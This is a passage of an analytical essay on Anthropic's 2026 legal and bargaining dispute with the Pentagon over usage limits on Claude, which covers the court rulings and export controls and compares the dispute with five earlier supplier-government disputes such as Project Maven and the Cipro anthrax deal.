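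Neither law supported everything Hegseth announced on February 27. His order that military contractors end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have applied even to a contractor that used Claude only for payroll. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this. They asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant it. The court replied that the Pentagon could enforce the order without a statute, by quietly giving future contracts to firms that obeyed. Several law firms had already suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

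The Pentagon also limited the harm to itself. The designation immediately cut Anthropic off from contractors' Pentagon work, but Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In the formula, this lowers C and leaves most of D in place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out the contradiction to the appeals court.

Mythos again increased what the government stood to lose by punishing Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that on May 19, government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials were working out how to adopt the new model against cyber threats. The White House let the NSA keep using Mythos but left the designation in place. A government that can make exceptions for the products it needs most can keep punishing their supplier elsewhere,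 so being pivotal for one task protects the supplier less than the example implies.

### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. If the government had used the Act to get Claude without the two limits, failing to agree would have meant a forced sale. That would have changed the disagreement point without harming Anthropic's other business.

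Suppose the government can compel the firm to sell at a price of 30. An unwilling supplier does only what the order requires, so the model is worth 90 to the government instead of 100. Under the order, the government gains 60 and the firm gains 10. A voluntary deal would raise their combined gain by 10, and if they split that equally, the government gets 65 and the firm 15. Threatening a punishment that would cost the firm 60 and the government 10 leads to the same split.

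A pivotal supplier is more exposed to the threat of compulsion than a replaceable one, because excluding it hurts the government, while compelling it to supply keeps the product available. The government has more reason to force a sale when the model is better.

The law might not have forced Anthropic to comply. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders generally let a company reject one if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was not a product it supplied. But the department can override these exceptions, and a court might have deferred to it during a war. An order to train a new model with fewer refusals would have been harder to enforce than an order to hand over an existing one, because the military would have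 had to rely on engineers who objected to the work.

### The June export controls

The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from June 12 to June 30, 2026, were potentially a much stronger punishment than the designation. They were aimed at foreign users but led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Such controls can therefore interrupt a developer's sales to businesses outside defence. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $3.3 billion every 18 days, more than 16 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. The controls covered only two models, so the actual loss must have been much smaller.

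The administration cited national security as the reason for the controls, and the public argument was about how much the models could help someone break into computer systems. Wingrove and Metz's account suggests that Anthropic got the controls eased by resolving security concerns, not by changing the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models.

No direct evidence ties the controls to the contract dispute. The timing suggests a link, because the Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Hegseth also used the episode to defend his decision to end Anthropic's contract. But the order came from the Commerce Department, and it cut off some NSA analysts while the White House was trying to keep that agency supplied. The government then lifted the controls while Anthropic was still refusing the Pentagon's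 terms, which would have been odd if the controls were meant to make it accept them.

Whatever the motive was, other developers may have concluded that a dispute with the Pentagon could affect whether they get the approval they need from Commerce to sell some products abroad. They can't be sure that officials will keep the two matters apart, and that uncertainty can affect negotiations even if no one makes a threat.

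### The estimated and actual harm

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Its lawyers had given a wider range in March, from hundreds of millions to multiple billions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the designation. A company asking for an emergency order has an incentive to stress the worst case, and the wide range suggests that Anthropic did not know how its customers would react.

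The company's annualised revenue still more than tripled during the dispute. A $3 billion loss would have equalled about eight weeks of revenue at March's pace, but only about 16 days' worth by the third quarter. Government lawyers cited the company's growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation.

The district court gave this argument little weight, because on March 26 it had temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. Later sales could not show what those measures would have done if they had stayed in force. But the designation under section 4713 stayed in force, so Anthropic's growth is fair evidence that the company could survive exclusion from Pentagon work. It is much weaker evidence that the company could survive a boycott by every military contractor, including some of the largest technology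 companies.

Anthropic's growth figures also don't measure how much faster it would have grown without the dispute. In September the company was still saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company growing this fast could have lost that much, but it is hard to count sales that never happened.

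### What the August ruling forbids

A court can weaken a threat by blocking some or all of the punishment. In the example, if a court order reduces the cost to the firm from 60 to 20, the government's share falls from 65 to 45 and the ban stays in place. The order has to come quickly because customers may leave before the court rules. The district court's temporary order in March came 17 days after Anthropic sued. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

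On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Government lawyers argued that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been explaining its views on how the government should use AI, which is a matter of public concern even during a negotiation. She also found that the government had not proved it would have taken the same measures over the contract terms alone.

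The government has more freedom to react to speech as an employer or customer than as a ruler. In bargaining, this distinction separates ordinary purchasing power from the power to punish. Lin held that the government went beyond its role as a customer when it banned Anthropic from every agency and ordered private companies to boycott it. She also noted that making a "public example" of one company deters others, which is closer to regulating an industry than to choosing a supplier. She would have ruled for Anthropic even under the looser test that applies to the government as a customer.

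At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Even Thayer, who thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's needs, agreed that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The Pentagon's assessment rested on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and the company could easily have corrected that mistake. She held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The law also requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Hegseth had only asserted that none existed.

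Lin's ruling did not stop the Pentagon from choosing another supplier. It protects public criticism more clearly than it protects refusal. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech, but most of her evidence of a motive came from officials' anger at the company's public statements. A supplier that refuses quietly and then loses its government work would have less evidence of a motive to show a court.

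### What the September ruling allows

On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the risk of someone "manipulating" a product requires no bad motive. The definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On the majority's reading, a company manipulates a model just by shaping how it behaves, and denies its function by stopping it from doing a task.

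According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely. But the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. The judges also thought that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. In their view, any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since put its case to the Pentagon and lost.

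On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had found the opposite about the measures before her. Both courts could be partly right, because Anthropic's refusal can explain why the Pentagon excluded it but not why Hegseth ordered contractors to end unrelated business with it. They do conflict over the designations themselves, because Hegseth made both on the same day and for much the same reasons. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is worded more narrowly.

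The appeals ruling matters more for the government's bargaining position. It lets the Pentagon treat a term as essential and exclude a supplier that refuses it, both from the Pentagon's own contracts and from other contractors' Pentagon work. This punishment is smaller than the one Hegseth announced, but it is lawful for now, which makes the threat more believable than one a court may block within weeks.

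### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means because Section 4713 lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". An open restriction in a contract is neither deceptive nor subversive. Frazier (2026) makes a related argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, where he says he thinks the records of Congress describe different threats from the one the majority found.

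Henderson also said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This is close to Nash's model, with the threat now present in every later negotiation even if no official mentions it.

The majority's definition could also discourage suppliers from enforcing their limits. A supplier that cannot enforce a restriction in its contract has little ability to deny the military anything. OpenAI says that it runs its model behind filters it controls, so it could block a task. That ability is closer to a supply chain risk, on the majority's reading, than an unenforceable promise would be, although Hegseth has shown no sign of objecting to OpenAI's filters. A developer that wants an enforceable limit would therefore depend on the Secretary's continued goodwill.

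The majority had a serious reason for reading the law broadly, since a model that refuses an order in battle can endanger soldiers whatever its maker intended. But the Pentagon can deal with that danger by ending a contract and telling its contractors not to use the model for military work. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules probably allowed this, and if she was right, the designation mainly added stigma and a warning to others.

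On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in the petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the required notice and justified doing so with a single sentence about urgency. The company says it received less protection than groups the government accuses of terrorism, and it cites Hegseth's attacks on its "ideology" as evidence of retaliation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

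The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a supplier that openly refuses a term could still lose its Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon could no longer use section 4713 to punish it for the refusal alone.

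## When have other suppliers' refusals changed a government's terms?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a single case, and an unusual one, because governments rarely declare a domestic supplier a security risk. Other companies have refused governments over prices, over how customers used their products, or during political quarrels. Five of these disputes have enough public records to compare what each side wanted, what alternatives it had and what it got.

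### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone video. Google supplied image recognition for it through a contractor, ECS Federal. After the arrangement became public in March 2018, several Google employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against it, according to The Intercept (2019). In early June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

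Google's employees objected to the Pentagon work itself, not to a new demand, so the two sides had no clause to redraft. Google played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been only about 0.2 percent of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, earned in 2018, and losing good engineers might have cost the company more.

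The Pentagon could also manage without Google. Microsoft and Amazon had competed for Maven work, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*. ECS Federal had been Maven's main support contractor since September 2017, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* notes, so the Pentagon did not need a new lead company. The Pentagon's inspector general later counted four Maven contracts issued between September 2018 and February 2020. Three went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE, according to Tech Inquiry. The Next Web (2019) reported that Palantir was working on Maven by December 2019. With other suppliers available, officials had little reason to threaten Google, and there is no public sign that they did.

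Maven then grew far beyond drone video. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands. By September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). More than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

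The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the protests at Google may have helped prompt them. But the Pentagon interprets and applies those principles itself, and they did not stop Maven from becoming a targeting system.

Replacing Google eventually left the Pentagon dependent on Palantir. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* traces the company's role from a $91.2 million contract in September 2020 to its certification as the only company able to supply the Maven Smart System. The Air Force had once paid for a second maker of fighter engines to escape a similar dependence on one supplier. Dependence on Palantir may cost the Pentagon money, but Palantir has not publicly tried to restrict what the military does with the software.

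Google's terms changed more than the Pentagon's. The company joined a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Employees objected again, but Nolan (2026) wrote in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that their leverage now appeared limited.

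### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, noting that its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

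The ministry's contract already contained the restriction, so Microsoft had to enforce a limit rather than negotiate one, but it could not easily tell whether the unit was breaking the terms. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had never looked at the ministry's data, only at Microsoft's own financial records and messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A cloud company that keeps such commitments may learn about a forbidden use only when someone leaks it.

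The Israeli military unit had probably moved its surveillance data off Microsoft's cloud before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's follow-up, says that the data amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes and was held in a Dutch data centre. The unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. CBS News attributed that plan to the same unnamed sources, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions, so the destination is uncertain.

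A fast move is technically plausible. A single connection running at 100 gigabits a second could carry 8,000 terabytes in about a week. Stored recordings are also much easier to move than software like Maven, which Palantir had to partly rebuild when it replaced Claude.

There is no published evidence that the unit stopped collecting or analysing the calls. That it moved the recordings instead of deleting them suggests that it meant to continue. Microsoft's investigation could not settle the question because, as The Decoder notes, nobody involved examined the contents of the data. According to an article in Lawfare, suppliers can limit state surveillance by cutting off service. Doing so can make surveillance harder, and losing Microsoft's AI tools may have slowed the unit down, but a supplier acting alone can do little more if another cloud company will take the data.

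Israel does not appear to have threatened Microsoft. It had little leverage, because Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year and a defence ministry the size of Israel's could not matter much to it. Microsoft did not end the relationship either. Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and campaigners complained that most of its contract with the military was intact, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

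When Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026, it still had a "standard commercial relationship" with the ministry, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reports that Microsoft promised stricter checks before deals with security agencies and closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances. These measures may prevent a similar contract, but they do not bind the Israeli government.

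### SpaceX and the 2025 contract review

On June 5, 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk fell out in public over a tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans*, 2025). He took this back within hours.

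Carrying out either threat would have hurt the government badly. In a letter to Marco Rubio, then the acting national security adviser, Warren pointed out that Dragon was the only American vessel that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, under a NASA contract worth about $5 billion. The other way to get there was on a Russian rocket.

The Pentagon had more choice, but not much. It had been counting on Vulcan, a new rocket from SpaceX's main rival, United Launch Alliance. Vulcan was approved late for military missions, so the Space Force moved two GPS satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9, according to Breaking Defense (2025). SpaceX launched the second on May 30, after a record three months of preparation.

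The government then tried to find out how much it depended on SpaceX. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and any viable competitors, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). A person familiar with the review called it "political ammunition" in case Trump decided to punish Musk, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*.

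Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials concluded NASA and the Pentagon needed most of SpaceX's contracts. Only a few faced further scrutiny, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*. Trump made his threat before his officials worked out how much carrying it out would harm the government, whereas in Nash's model a government considers that harm before making a threat.

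SpaceX was also constrained, because the government provides about a fifth of its revenue and licenses its launches. Grounding Dragon over a political argument would also have given every other customer a reason to look elsewhere, and Semafor notes that some countries were already seeking alternatives to SpaceX's satellites. The government could also punish SpaceX with less disruption to itself by withholding new work than by cancelling existing contracts. Fox Business reported that Pentagon officials were considering giving SpaceX a smaller role in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The government already relied on the services covered by the contracts under review, but it could still choose another supplier for Golden Dome.

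Of the five cases, SpaceX comes closest to being a pivotal supplier, but it was not asking for a higher price or a limit on use. Its position protected its existing contracts. The quarrel did not test whether that position could also have won it new terms.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had limited the Ukrainian military's ability to control drones through Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. By June the Pentagon had signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. It did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether the contract came with fewer restrictions.

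### Vertex and England's health service

In the late 2010s, the American company Vertex made the only drugs that treated the underlying cause of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and shortens lives. The National Health Service (NHS) was the only buyer that could supply them to nearly everyone in England who needed them. Neither side could replace the other there, so the market was close to a bilateral monopoly.

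In June 2016 the body that judges whether medicines are worth their price to the NHS rejected Orkambi, a Vertex drug. Orkambi would have cost £104,000 per patient per year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS Scotland to provide £100,000-per-year cystic fibrosis drug* (2019). The NHS demanded a much lower price and Vertex refused. In July 2018 Vertex turned down an offer of about £500 million over five years for its cystic fibrosis drugs. The yearly amount was about 4 percent of Vertex's revenue that year, so the company could afford to refuse it.

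About 5,000 people in England could eventually benefit from Vertex's drugs. Treating all of them at Orkambi's list price would have cost around £520 million a year, about five times what the NHS had offered.

British law gave the government a way around Vertex's patents called Crown use, which lets it use a patented invention for public services if it pays compensation. Campaigners urged ministers to use this power, and some families arranged to import a cheaper copy of the drug from Argentina. But the government would have needed a manufacturer that could reliably supply thousands of patients, and it would probably have faced a long court case and anger from the pharmaceutical industry. Ministers never used the power. Vertex may have worried that they would, but there is no public evidence that this affected the price.

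The two sides finally agreed on October 24, 2019. Patients would get three drugs, Orkambi, Symkevi and Kalydeco, with no cap on patient numbers (NHS England, 2019). The deal also covered any new uses that regulators approved (Vertex, 2019). It ran for two years at a reduced price, with Vertex supplying data on how well the drugs worked (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NHS England strikes deal with Orkambi manufacturer*, 2019). The price is secret, but the NHS said it was "consistent with" its other agreements of this kind, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. That suggests Vertex moved further than the NHS did. But Vertex could equally have said that the price recognised the drugs' value, and nobody outside the deal could have contradicted either side.

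Unlike in Rubinstein's model, the delay mostly harmed people who were not part of the negotiations. Patients lost lung function that they might never regain. Meanwhile, the NHS spent the money it would have paid Vertex on other patients. Vertex gave up roughly £125 million in sales between July 2018 and October 2019, calculated at the price the NHS offered, but it avoided a low price that health services in other countries might also have demanded.

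By the autumn of 2019, further delay had become harder to justify. Patients and their families had campaigned for four years, according to *Life-saving cystic fibrosis drugs to be prescribed for free on NHS* (Woodcock, 2019). On September 12, Scotland had signed its own five-year deal with Vertex at a confidential discount. English ministers then had to explain why Scottish patients could get drugs that English patients could not, and Vertex had shown that it would lower its price for part of the United Kingdom.

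Vertex also had a better drug coming. American regulators approved its new triple therapy that October, and Vertex promised in the English agreement to submit it for appraisal. Orkambi was about to lose much of its value, as an older AI model does when its successor appears, so Vertex had less to gain by holding out for better terms.

Secrecy probably helped as well, because every other health service could have asked Vertex for the same discount if it had been public.

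### Bayer and the anthrax attacks

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government wanted a large stockpile of Cipro, an antibiotic that the German company Bayer sold under a patent lasting until 2003. According to *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?* (Morten and Duan, 2020), Bayer said it would need almost two years to make enough. Generic drug makers thought they could do it in three months, but Bayer refused to license the patent to them.

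The government did not need Bayer's permission to buy generic Cipro, because Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code lets it use any patented invention, or have another company make it, and leaves the owner only the right to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". *Administration Announces Deal to Purchase Cipro at Discounted Price* (Bradsher and Andrews, 2001) reports that Barr Laboratories, a generic manufacturer, said it could be making 30 to 40 million tablets a month within six weeks and could sell them for less than $1 each if it paid no royalties. Even if a court had awarded Bayer 20 cents a tablet, the government would have paid less than $1.20, well below the $1.77 it had been paying.

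Other antibiotics also worked against the strains in the attacks, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' announcement of the eventual deal (HHS, 2001). Cipro was to make up only about 10 percent of the national reserve.

Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, at first gave up this advantage by saying that overriding the patent would be illegal. Morten and Duan suggest that the administration feared weakening its opposition to poorer countries' efforts to override patents on HIV drugs. Within a week, Thompson was publicly demanding that Bayer match generic prices. On October 23 Bayer offered between $1.75 and $1.83 a tablet, and Thompson refused. The next day they agreed on 95 cents for 100 million tablets, a cut of 46 percent that saved the government $82 million. The government could buy a second 100 million at 85 cents and a third at 75 cents.

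Participants disagree about whether Thompson used the patent as a threat. Most accounts from the time and since say he did. His general counsel, Alex Azar, later insisted that Thompson had told Bayer only that he was willing to ask Congress for authority to buy generics. Bayer's American chief executive, Helge Wehmeier, claimed the negotiation took less than ten minutes and involved no such pressure. Wehmeier's version is hard to believe, because Bradsher and Andrews describe him arriving at the department on the Tuesday afternoon, predicting a brief visit, and staying into the evening.

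The difference between the other two accounts matters more legally than it does for the price. If a buyer tells a seller that it will seek the power to buy elsewhere, the seller has to consider what it will earn if the buyer succeeds. Bayer later said in a financial filing that the American and Canadian governments had "contemplated compulsory licensing", so it had evidently taken the possibility seriously.

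Bayer would probably have given some discount without any threat, because the government was placing a huge order and the company was spending $3 million on newspaper advertisements to show that it was helping in a crisis. Canada gives a rough comparison. It went further than the United States by ordering a generic version, but then paid Bayer $1.30 a tablet for only a million tablets. The size of the United States' order may therefore explain part of its lower price.

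Thompson may still have paid too much. KFF Health News' *HHS to Buy Cipro at Two Different Prices* reports that part of the order cost only 43 cents a tablet, under a separate programme for hospitals and clinics that treat poor patients. Soon after the deal, three other drug companies offered large quantities of their antibiotics free if regulators would approve them for anthrax (Bradsher, 2001, *Bayer Halves Price for Cipro, but Rivals Offer Drugs Free*).

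Bayer gave up $82 million but kept its patent, and the government never authorised a copy. Bayer therefore still decided who could sell Cipro to American pharmacies, where the wholesale price was $4.67 a tablet. That control was worth far more to Bayer than the sum it gave up, since about two-thirds of its Cipro sales were in the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Innovation and Intellectual Property Issues in Homeland Security* notes that the government could do the same with other technologies that matter to national security. That approach would be much less useful against an AI developer. A patent has to explain how to make the invention, so Barr could copy Cipro without Bayer's help. But the most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, which the developer keeps secret, and the right to use a patented method would not let another company reproduce them.

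### The five cases compared

The table gives each government's share of the supplier's sales as closely as public figures allow.

| Case | How replaceable was the supplier? | State's share of supplier's sales | Legal threats available | At issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the Pentagon, 2018 | Easily replaced | Under 0.01% for the $9 million contract | None reported | Use | Google left and Maven grew |
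| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | Easily replaced for storage | Unpublished, probably tiny | None reported | Use | Microsoft cut some services; no sign that surveillance stopped |
| SpaceX and the US, 2025 | Hard to replace | About 21% | Cancelling contracts, refusing licences | Neither | Most contracts judged too important to cut |
| Vertex and the NHS, 2016–2019 | No equivalent drug | About 4% at the NHS's 2018 offer | Crown use of patents | Price | Secret discount after more than three years |
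| Bayer and the US, 2001 | Replaceable within months | Under 1% for the Cipro order | Section 1498 | Price | Price cut by 46% |

The price changed in both disputes about price. In the two disputes about use, neither government is known to have accepted a new limit or changed what it did. These cases fit the idea that governments concede more easily on price than on control over use.

The suppliers in the price disputes did not get their way by refusing. Bayer's price fell by almost half within a day of its offer. Vertex may have got more than the NHS first wanted to pay, or it may have held out for three years and then given in. TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, is a better example of a supplier that gained by refusing.

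We also can't separate the effect of what each dispute was about from the effect of the government having alternatives. Google and Microsoft were asking for control over how their technology was used, but they were also easy to replace. If the Pentagon had been unable to analyse drone video without Google, it might have accepted some limits to keep the company. None of the five cases involves an irreplaceable supplier demanding limits on use, so we can't tell from them how a government would respond to one.

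The state's share of a supplier's sales explains little about how these disputes ended. SpaceX relied most on its government customer and kept most of its contracts. Google and Bayer each had well under 1 percent of their sales at stake in the contract, yet Google withdrew and Bayer gave in. Bayer had far more to lose outside the contract, because a government that overrode its patent once might have done so again. Google faced no comparable threat, and its own staff were pressing it to leave.

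Five cases could not establish a rule even if they matched better. They come from different industries and legal systems over almost 25 years, and each became well known because it was dramatic. The accounts of Unit 8200's data and the SpaceX review rely heavily on anonymous sources. Disputes that officials and lawyers settle quietly are missing, and those may be the ones where limits on use survive. The NSA's reported concession to Anthropic, for example, became public only because officials talked about it.
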